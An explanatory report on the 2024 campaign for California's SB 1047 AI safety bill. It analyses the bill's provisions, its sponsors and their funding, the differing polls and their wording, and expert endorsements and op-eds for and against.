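# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's public campaign for California's SB 1047: polling, endorsements and op-eds

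## The bill, its sponsors and the case they made

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the risks of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Three outside organisations worked on the bill with Wiener and campaigned for it publicly. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund), the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit.

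### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined until 2027 as models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts but not the dollar figures.

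The bill targeted "critical harms": mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

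Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- build in the ability to shut down promptly the training run and every copy under the developer's control
- write and follow a "safety and security protocol", and publish it with redactions. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown.

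The bill required the developer to test the model before release, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill set no numerical level of safety. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similar models.

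From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement for the Attorney General, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees and contractors could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not punish them for doing so.

The bill made the Attorney General its main enforcer, with the power to sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

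The last part of the bill called for a consortium to design a framework for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The work would go ahead only if a later state budget paid for it.

### The three sponsors

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside organisations that help to shape it and campaign for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists three co-sponsors: the Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth organisation that works on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic policy group.

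The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024), dates the Action Fund's launch to 2024 and describes a formal launch event in Washington in July. The Action Fund was therefore sponsoring a major bill some months before its official debut. Its usual spokesman was Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, whom Rodriguez interviewed about the bill for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher and the executive director of CAIS, also spoke publicly for the bill. When the Assembly passed it, Wiener's press release on the California State Senate website quoted Calvin for the Action Fund and Hendrycks for CAIS.

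Calvin told the podcast host Nathan Labenz how the Action Fund began, and Pirate Wires' *California’s Controversial AI Bill* reprinted part of his account. He said CAIS was receiving many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, and wanted a vehicle for more direct policy work than a 501(c)(3) can do. Most American charities are 501(c)(3)s, which may do only limited lobbying. His explanation implies that the Action Fund has a different tax status. CAIS's review of the year lists the bill as part of its advocacy work but gives no figure for lobbying expenses.

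Accounts differ on how much of the bill came from the sponsors. According to Calvin, Wiener published a statement of intent in 2023 and then asked the Action Fund and the other two groups to help fill it out. They gave technical advice, and Wiener and his staff decided what went in. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, an article for the same hostile outlet, Pirate Wires, went further, writing that CAIS's "lobbying arm" helped draft the bill. A friendly account, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, relies on anonymous supporters and credits the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail. Its author only supposes that CAIS supplied the technical expertise, but is more definite that CalCompute came from the economic policy group. These accounts are compatible, because advising on technical definitions is a way of helping to draft a bill,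 and Gorrell's wording doesn't contradict Calvin's claim that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, shared much of their publicity. Their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), quotes one person from each group. But reporters who wanted to interview the professors, former OpenAI employees or Hollywood actors on its list of supporters had to write to an address at CAIS's domain.

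### The argument on the campaign website

The campaign's website, SafeSecureAI, carried material from Wiener and more than one sponsor. Its main page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, argued that the bill covered only models larger than any then in existence, and that most startups, and everyone who only built applications on top of a model, would have few or no new duties. It also said that developers would assess their own models without needing a government agency's approval, and that leading companies were already doing similar tests after making voluntary commitments to the White House. Calvin called the bill "light-touch, common-sense legislation" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on the same site.

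The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), independently supported this. It called the requirements "not onerous" and put the most advanced models of the day at about a tenth of the computing threshold. The website was less accurate about CalCompute, saying that the bill "creates" a new research cluster. That was close to the wording of earlier drafts, but the final bill called only for a plan to create one. A later document, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, described this correctly.

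The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) disputed the claim about startups in a letter to Wiener of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). It argued that the threshold would not protect many AI startups, because they had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that the bill covered fine-tuning whatever it cost. On the first point, the firm confused the money a company raises with the cost of computing for a single model. On the second, it was half right. The June text had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning, though the legislature later added one, but it did have a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Andreessen Horowitz counted at least three existing models above that number, but it was counting the operations used to train them from scratch. The clause applied to further training, on that scale, of a model that was already covered, which few startups could have afforded.

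Wiener and the sponsors constantly argued that the large developers had already agreed to what the bill required. This was true of testing, the core of the bill, since the developers had publicly agreed to test their models for dangerous capabilities. But they had not agreed to annual audits, signed statements to the Attorney General or penalties in the tens of millions. Hendrycks also told Bloomberg that the bill would turn into law what was otherwise an executive order that a later president could rescind. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

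### Would developers go to prison?

The angriest dispute was over a requirement in earlier versions of the bill that developers certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, wrote in its opposition letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

In a letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this categorically false. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer does not commit it by predicting wrongly or because its model later causes harm.

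In its reply, Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded the definition and made a narrower objection. It argued that an officer would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that a model might reasonably cause, which nobody can state precisely. Honest officers would have to guess which risks to list, under threat of criminal charges. Their lawyers would tell them to list everything, so the state would learn very little from the certificates.

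*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, agreed with Wiener about perjury law. A conviction requires proof that the person knew the statement was false, and prosecutors seldom bring such cases. The commentary also noted the concern that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the provision. Y Combinator's statement was therefore wrong, but the complaint about swearing to uncertain forecasts was fair. Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August.

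Wiener's letter, written to correct other people's exaggerations about the bill, understated its reach. He assured startups that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text also allowed action over an imminent threat to public safety, as the campaign stated on its own website. According to Brookings, the Attorney General could at that stage sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred.

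### The shutdown requirement and open models

The second dispute was over what opponents called the kill switch. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and adapt the model. If the original developer had to be able to turn off every copy, such releases would be impossible.

In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, Lofgren (2024) objected that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Zoe Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, so her objection was harder to dismiss than a venture capitalist's. Wiener (2024) answered four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that developers had to be able to shut down only the models in their possession, and not copies made from weights they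 had released.

The shutdown requirement was plainly meant to cover only models under the developer's control, and the Assembly committee had read it that way in June. But as Brookings pointed out, the definition of a full shutdown limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" and put no such limit on "a covered model". Wiener had told Y Combinator in July that an amendment made the point "crystal clear", but it did not quite do so, and the final text added the missing words.

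His answer on the kill switch did not address Lofgren's further objection that developers might stop releasing models because they might be liable for what strangers did with them. Brookings agreed in part, saying the bill would discourage open release wherever a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model. It added that existing negligence law might already have the same effect. Much of this disagreement is about whether discouraging such releases is good, which redrafting the bill could not have settled.

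She also complained that the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and ignored present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that California handles such problems in separate bills, and listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature.

Eight more House Democrats from California, including Nancy Pelosi, came out against the bill. *Setting the Record Straight*, the reply on the campaign website, came from a co-sponsor, Encode Justice, rather than the Action Fund. In it, Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, repeated much of Wiener's case and added the campaign's figure of 77% support among likely voters. Lofgren had objected that federal testing guidance did not yet exist. Gandhi answered that the federal standards institute had released it in July, but he was less careful than Wiener, who had acknowledged that the July document was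 a draft.

### Funding and motives

Critics also attacked the people behind the bill. Goldman (2024) reported in the Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that CAIS is funded by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. That movement seeks the most effective ways of doing good and gives much attention to the danger of human extinction from AI. When someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." The suggestion was that a small movement with rich donors had written its private fears into state law.

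The sponsors mostly answered by pointing to the bill. Hendrycks said that venture capitalists would oppose it "irrespective of its content" and that the bill was about national security. Gandhi called its aims "super-reasonable". Wiener told Lofgren that the bill did not focus on "Terminator" scenarios and that the catastrophes it addressed were not necessarily existential.

The text of the bill supports Wiener's answer, since its list of critical harms does not include extinction. His answer is weaker as a description of why people backed the bill. In 2023 CAIS had organised a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recommended the bill as a response to "loss of control" that might end in human extinction. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, described its purpose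 as reducing the risk of existential catastrophe.

The critics were right that much of the early effort and at least some of the money came from that movement, but that does not mean the bill served only that movement. Economic Security California Action came from ordinary progressive politics, and labour unions and women's groups joined later for their own reasons. Goldman's report concerns grants to CAIS and does not establish who paid for the Action Fund's campaign.

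A more specific charge concerned Hendrycks's business interests. He advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and Gorrell reported that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, whose AI safety compliance tools seemed well placed to supply the data that the bill's audits would require. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks then gave away about $20 million of equity in AI companies so that opponents could not use it against the bill.

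The conflict of interest was real while it lasted, because a law that requires audits creates customers for anyone who sells audit tools. But the history of the audit clause makes a scheme to profit from it less likely. The version before the Senate in April called for developers to conduct audits only "as appropriate", though it included a system for accrediting outside certifiers. The Assembly committee's amendments in June added mandatory third-party audits starting in 2028, and the final bill moved the start date up to 2026.

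## What the polls asked and what they found

The Action Fund's best-known evidence of public support was a survey in which 77% of likely California voters backed safety testing for the most powerful AI systems. Several other organisations polled on the bill in 2024, and one found only 28% in favour. The difference is mostly due to the questions they asked.

### The Binder poll

David Binder Research summarised the poll in *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) but did not name its client there. The link to the Action Fund comes from the press. Lee and Hussain (2024) reported in the Los Angeles Times story *California Lawmakers Consider Action to Regulate AI* that the Action Fund had commissioned the poll, and The American Prospect attributed it to the lobbying arm of CAIS. No other poll on the bill has a known link to the Action Fund.

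The firm interviewed 800 likely November voters between 18 and 22 May 2024. It picked them by voting history and reached them by mobile phone, landline, email and text message, in English and Spanish. The question described a proposal to make California companies test the next generation of the most powerful AI systems for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could do catastrophic harm, its developer would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The question gave three examples of such harm: the creation of biological weapons, a shutdown of the power grid and disruption of the financial system. The Attorney General could hold a company accountable if it failed to test or add safeguards.

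The main results were:

- 77% supported the proposal, 55% of them strongly as a share of all voters. Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents.
- Support rose to 82% after the firm gave people information about the bill's core provisions.
- 66% distrusted technology companies to focus adequately on safety, and 25% trusted them.
- 86% called AI safety rules an important priority for California, including 61% who called them very important.

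The firm opened its summary by claiming that the "vast majority" of voters saw action as a very high priority, but "vast majority" fits the 86% figure better than the 61%.

The margin of error was ±3.5 percentage points, which follows from the number of people interviewed. If a pollster drew many random samples of n people, about 95% of the results would fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the true share, p. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually set p at 0.5. For 800 people:

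1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The margin of error is a little smaller at 77%, about 2.9 points, and larger for subgroups. The firm did not publish how many Republicans it interviewed, but if it interviewed 200, the margin on their 73% would be about six points.

The margin of error accounts only for random sampling error. If the firm had asked 80,000 people the same question, the margin would have fallen to about a third of a percentage point, but any bias from the question's wording would have remained.

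The question described the bill's central duty accurately enough, but it justified that duty with three alarming examples and gave no reason to oppose it. It left out the cost to developers, the new state office the bill then proposed, the certificates under penalty of perjury and the possible effect on open models. Few people who heard only this description would object to "reasonable safeguards" against biological weapons.

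The five-point increase to 82% is harder to interpret because the firm did not publish the information it gave people before asking again. If that information described the same provisions at greater length, the increase is unsurprising. The firm did not report testing whether support changed when people heard the opponents' arguments.

### Polls by other organisations

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, ran three polls on the bill over the summer. The first, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), asked 1,000 Californians on 9 July about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. The question included both sides' arguments. Supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents accused them of fearmongering and said the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and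 hit small and open source developers hardest. Of those polled, 59% were in favour, 20% were against and 22% were not sure.

The AI Policy Institute's press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, put support among tech workers at 64% but did not give the number of tech workers in the sample. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also publicised the poll in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

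The AI Policy Institute's second poll, on 4 and 5 August, found 65% in favour and 25% against. *Poll*, the think tank's press release on it, partly argued against changes that the AI company Anthropic wanted. It reported that 69% of voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only afterwards. A third poll, which The American Prospect reported on 28 August, found 70% support.

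The rise from 59% to 65% may be due to chance. The institute gave a margin of error of about five points for each of the first two polls, although the simple formula for a random sample gives about three for 1,000 people. The larger margin presumably allows for heavy weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample resembles the electorate. July's margin of 5.2 points is what a random sample of about 355 people would give.

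The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a very different result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28% of likely voters supported SB 1047, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 people online from 9 to 12 August. Just before the question on the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then read in the question that the bill would create a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, and would make small startups pay "potentially" tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs away. The question gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety.

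Wiener called this "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen." A push poll, in this sense, is a survey worded to steer people to an answer. A Democratic strategist with no role in the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased" and expressed surprise that it had produced only 46% opposition. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language. The bill did at that point propose a new state office and penalties of that size, but the sentence beginning "Some say" was not language from the bill, and the bill's $100 million threshold made the line about small startups badly misleading.

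The Binder question was one-sided because of what it left out. The Chamber's question was also one-sided, and it misrepresented who would have to pay.

Economic Security Project Action, which described itself as a co-sponsor of the bill, later commissioned the polling company YouGov to run a national poll, according to the group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The questionnaire, in the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), copied the Binder description almost word for word after an introduction about the bill's possible national effects. Of 1,136 registered voters across the United States, 78% supported the bill and 12% opposed it. Asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject it, 80% said he should sign, but this second question had no "not sure" option. YouGov cautions that its margin of error, ±3.1 points, excludes non-sampling errors.

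### The critics' objection and the joint poll

The journalist Garrison Lovely acknowledged that sympathetic groups had produced the favourable polls and that opponents dismissed them as biased. This objection applies most clearly to the two polls that sponsors paid for. The AI Policy Institute was not a sponsor, but it was not a neutral pollster either. In its press releases, it describes its purpose as to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to pressure lawmakers to act.

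In September the AI Policy Institute wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill and a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. According to the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, they did this after criticism of earlier research that had found wide support for the bill. Astral Codex Ten presented the joint poll as the supporters' answer to the Chamber's poll and called it an "adversarial collaboration", meaning a study that people on opposite sides design together.

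The agreed question listed safety protocols, audits, compliance certificates, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It gave the opponents' argument first, that the bill might harm open source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, and then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of 1,018 likely California voters polled on 13 and 14 September, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

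This is the best estimate of how Californians reacted to the bill after hearing from both sides. A critic helped choose the wording, which addresses the complaint about it. Support was lower on the other questions. With a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the question named prominent people and organisations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%, with 19% unsure.

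| Sponsor and pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents heard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund, by David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Purpose and main duties, no opposing argument | 77% for; share against not published |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 California voters | Testing and liability, with both sides' arguments | 59% for, 20% against |
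| AI Policy Institute | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Opening question not in the press release; later questions gave both sides' arguments | 65% for, 25% against |
| Chamber of Commerce, by Rosenblatt | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | New agency, fines on startups, lost jobs; no supporting argument | 28% for, 46% against |
| AI Policy Institute, as reported by The American Prospect | Published by 28 August | California voters | Testing and liability, with both sides' arguments | 70% for |
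| Economic Security Project Action, by YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | Binder wording, almost unchanged | 78% for, 12% against; 80% for signing |
| AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Wording agreed with a critic, with both sides' arguments | 62% for, 25% against |

### Why the answers differed

Two comparisons suggest that the wording mattered most. The Binder and YouGov polls used the same description of the bill and found 77% and 78% support, with 55% and 54% strongly in favour, even though different firms conducted them with different populations almost four months apart. The Chamber's poll began four days after the AI Policy Institute's second poll ended, in the same state and with a sample of about the same size, but it used a hostile description and found support 37 points lower. Neither sampling error nor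 a change of opinion in one week could plausibly explain that gap.

Most respondents probably based their opinion of the bill on the pollster's description. Rosenblatt found that 87% of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but neither he nor the Binder firm reported how many had heard of SB 1047. In the institute's July poll, 38% were not sure how their state legislators should vote on the bill and 34% were not sure whether Newsom should sign it, even after about a dozen questions on the subject.

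The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In that July poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign and 14% wanted a veto, so 79% of those who gave an opinion favored signing. YouGov's national figure was 80%, but respondents couldn't answer "not sure", so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean that more people had been persuaded.

The claim of bipartisan support was especially sensitive to wording. The Binder poll found near-consensus, with a gap of only nine points between Democrats and Republicans, and the firm described such agreement across the parties as "rarely witnessed". In July, after hearing both sides, 71% of Democrats but only 44% of Republicans supported the bill, with 33% of Republicans against. The joint poll found a narrower gap, with support from 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

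Support was also less even by race. In the Binder poll, 82% of African American voters supported the proposal after receiving the additional information. In the AI Policy Institute's July breakdown (2024), support among Black voters was 43%, and 36% were not sure. Both polls probably reached few Black voters, so neither figure is precise, but the gap is large.

The favourable polls reflected real support for the bill. In every poll that gave both sides' arguments, supporters clearly outnumbered opponents, by more than two to one in the joint poll. KQED also cited independent evidence of the general mood, a Pew Research Center finding that 67% of Americans who were familiar with chatbots worried more that government rules would not go far enough than that they would go too far.

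Public support for the bill does not necessarily change how people vote. In July, 47% of respondents said their representative's support for the bill would not affect their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues.

### How the 77% figure spread

The Los Angeles Times published the figure on 19 June. Lee and Hussain named the Action Fund as the client and wrote that 77% supported "the proposal to subject AI systems to safety testing", a careful description of what people had been asked. The news site Vox cited the poll on 19 July. Wiener's office cited it in an August press release on the California State Senate website about the bill passing the Assembly.

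As the 77% figure spread, organisations described it less precisely. The American Prospect reported 77% support "for the bill", although the Binder firm's published question described a proposal and did not name SB 1047. In September Economic Security Project Action wrote that 77% of California voters favoured the bill, and described the 66% who distrusted technology companies as "over two-thirds". By then the legislature had amended the bill several times since the May interviews. Binder's description was general enough to fit the final version, but the firm had not asked voters about the audits, penalties and other details that the two sides disputed.

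## Endorsements and op-eds: Hinton, Bengio, Musk and others

Polls measured what voters wanted, but few voters could judge whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The campaign for SB 1047 relied on scientists to assess that risk, starting on the day Wiener announced the bill. The bill's opponents soon had the support of famous scientists too.

### The first statements, February 2024

On 8 February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office published statements of support from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind systems such as ChatGPT.

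Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called the bill's approach "very sensible" and said that the risks required "legislation with real teeth". He said California was a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there. Bengio said that AI systems above a certain level of capability could threaten democracies and public safety, so they needed proper testing. He considered the bill a practical way to do this and a major step towards what he had already recommended to legislators.

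The release also quoted two startup founders, a former assistant secretary of defense and a retired Air Force general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre. These endorsements were therefore in place before the public campaign began. Calvin spoke for the Action Fund in the same release, but Wiener's office did not disclose who had approached the scientists.

### The experts' letter of 7 August

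Six months later, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Newsom, Senate President pro Tempore Mike McGuire and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a standard AI textbook, and Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons.

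The four called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation," citing what it left out. Like the campaign's website, they stressed that developers would assess their own risks without needing government approval. They added that the bill did not impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful.

The list was accurate but selective, leaving out the yearly outside audits. Hinton, who in February had wanted "real teeth", now signed a letter calling the bill "remarkably light-touch". The two descriptions are compatible if the bill's duties were light and its penalties serious, but the emphasis had changed as opponents attacked the bill as heavy-handed.

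Some investors had dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction scenarios". The signatories admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them likely and serious enough to justify testing and precautions. They argued that companies should not mind being accountable for the risks if they were fictional, and that it would be irresponsible to be unprepared if they were real. The first argument is weak, because a company that thinks a catastrophe impossible still has to pay for tests, audits and lawyers. The second is stronger, since a modest precaution can be worth its cost even when a disaster is unlikely, but it depends on the precaution being modest, which the two sides disputed.

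The letter gave five reasons why the bill would not drive startups out of California:

- It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, which only the largest startups could afford.
- Large developers had already agreed to many of its safety measures.
- Similar rules in Europe and China were stricter.
- It applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were.
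- Basic safety checks would strengthen public confidence, which AI companies needed.

The first point was nearly right, though it overlooked the clause on further training of covered models, which still had no minimum cost. But Wiener's office had put the cost of 10^26 operations at over $100 million, so the 3 × 10^25 operations needed to trigger the clause would have cost about $30 million. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) described the $10 million minimum that the legislature added later in August as protection for open source developers. That minimum would have exempted nobody until the price of computing fell by about two-thirds.

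The point about headquarters is a good answer to the threat of relocation, because a company that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would have gained nothing. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener used the same reasoning when he called the threat a "tired argument". But a company could still stay in California and withhold a particular model from the state. The signatories gave no details to support their comparison with Europe and China, and their claim about public confidence was a prediction. The Binder poll found widespread distrust of technology companies but did not include a question about whether this law would reduce it.

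The four shared the letter exclusively with TIME, which also published emailed comments from Bengio and Lessig. Bengio wrote that companies competing for profit and market share would not solve these risks on their own. The campaign helped circulate the letter by hosting the full text on its website, but no known source shows that the Action Fund organised it. The letter shares arguments and phrases such as "common-sense" and "light-touch" with the campaign's own material, but people on the same side of a dispute often borrow each other's language.

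### Fei-Fei Li's op-ed and Bengio's reply

The day before the letter, Fortune had published the opponents' most influential op-ed. Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, wrote as a Stanford computer scientist who favoured AI regulation but not this bill. She made four main objections:

- The bill would hold original developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, which they could not predict.
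- Its "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, because the developer might delete them.
- Students and academic researchers would lose access to the models they needed.
- It ignored bias and deepfakes, and relied instead on an arbitrary threshold of computing power and cost.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered the first objection in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open reply. He argued that developers only had to take reasonable safeguards against a short list of extreme harms, not predict every use of a model.

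Lofgren made the same claim about the kill switch the next day, but it was a misreading of the bill's intent. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* also called the claim false, but agreed that the bill would discourage Meta from releasing its Llama models openly, because doing so would increase its liability. Academics would then lose access to those models even if no one could switch them off, so Li's conclusion about academia was more plausible than the reason she gave for it.

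Her worry that the bill might one day cover universities' own models was less likely to come true. She acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, and a university would have crossed it only by spending over $100 million to train a single model.

Bengio answered Li in Fortune on 15 August. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, praised her scientific work and shared her wish for a "moonshot mentality" in AI, but argued that a moonshot needs rigorous safety protocols. Much of his case repeated the letter, and most of what he added was about open source. He said he had supported it all his life but did not consider it good in every circumstance, and that society should weigh its risks and benefits democratically. He gave the same answer as Wiener on the kill switch, but conceded that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking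 exercise".

This was franker than the campaign's usual assurances, since he accepted that the bill might restrict some open releases. His main example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, which the developer could no longer stop. The example shows that an open release is irreversible, but it matches the bill poorly because it involves neither mass casualties nor $500 million of damage to infrastructure. If anything, it supports Li's complaint that the bill overlooked harms that were already happening.

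Bengio also praised the bill for relying on companies' own assessments and then wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". The bill's outside audits partly resolve this contradiction, because an auditor would check whether the company had followed the bill's requirements, though the company would still write its own safety protocol.

Both sides had help with publicity. A note under Bengio's op-ed disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated it, and there is no sign that the Action Fund took part. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted Li's article the day after it appeared, in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Eight members of Congress who opposed the bill also sided with her, according to Fortune.

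Fortune's note on Li did not mention her AI startup, World Labs, which had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's most vocal opponent among investors. The documentary maker thought the firm's talking points had reached Congress through Li. The order of events allows this, but similar arguments are no better evidence of coordination here than they were for the experts' letter. After vetoing the bill, Newsom proposed a task force led by Li to develop new guardrails (Fortune, 2024).

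### What expert support can show when experts disagree

Like Li, the computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed the bill. Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argued in *Blenders versus bombs or why California's proposed AI law is bad* that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, since the same technology can be used in both harmless and dangerous products. He thought it practically impossible for a developer to ensure that nobody would use its model to cause, for example, $500 million of damage. He told Goldman that the amendments had not addressed the concerns he had raised with Wiener. He also said he would welcome a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography.

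The legislature later weakened Ng's point about liability by replacing "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a lower standard. His general principle works well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect. It is less useful against someone who adapts a model to make a biological weapon, because that person is already breaking the law and will ignore another rule. In such cases, the model's developer is often the only company a regulator can realistically reach.

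On 12 July Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, shared an argument by Ng and wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". Hetzner (2024) reproduced the post in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who both supported the bill.

A legislator could learn very little from that split about who was right. Both campaigns chose which experts to promote, so counting the names on each side does not measure opinion in the field. A survey would measure it better. In February, Wiener's office cited one in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to be a higher priority in AI research. But that question was not about SB 1047, and someone could want more safety research and still oppose the bill.

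The support of Hinton, Bengio and Russell showed that serious researchers considered the dangers plausible, which made the charge of "science fiction" harder to sustain. It was much weaker evidence on whether startups would leave California or how a jury would interpret "reasonable care". Those are questions of economics and law, and Lessig was the only lawyer among the letter's four signatories. Li, Ng and LeCun were also outside their field when they predicted the effects of liability. Expertise in AI hardly mattered for the claim about the kill switch, because anyone could check it against the bill.

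The experts' interests also matter. LeCun's employer released the open models that the bill was most likely to affect, and one of Li's investors was fighting it. These ties don't refute either of them, and both may have held the same views anyway. Policy analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the debate about open and closed models "not simple or binary". Much of the disagreement among the scientists was about how to weigh open research against rare disasters, which technical knowledge alone does not settle.

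### Elon Musk's endorsement

Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted. He owned an AI company, xAI, that the bill would probably regulate, so he seemed to have more to lose by supporting it than a professor did. He hedged his endorsement, writing on X that it was "a tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should "probably" pass the bill. He added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, as for any technology that might endanger the public. Business Insider called him an unexpected supporter and reported that he described backing the bill as a "bitter pill".

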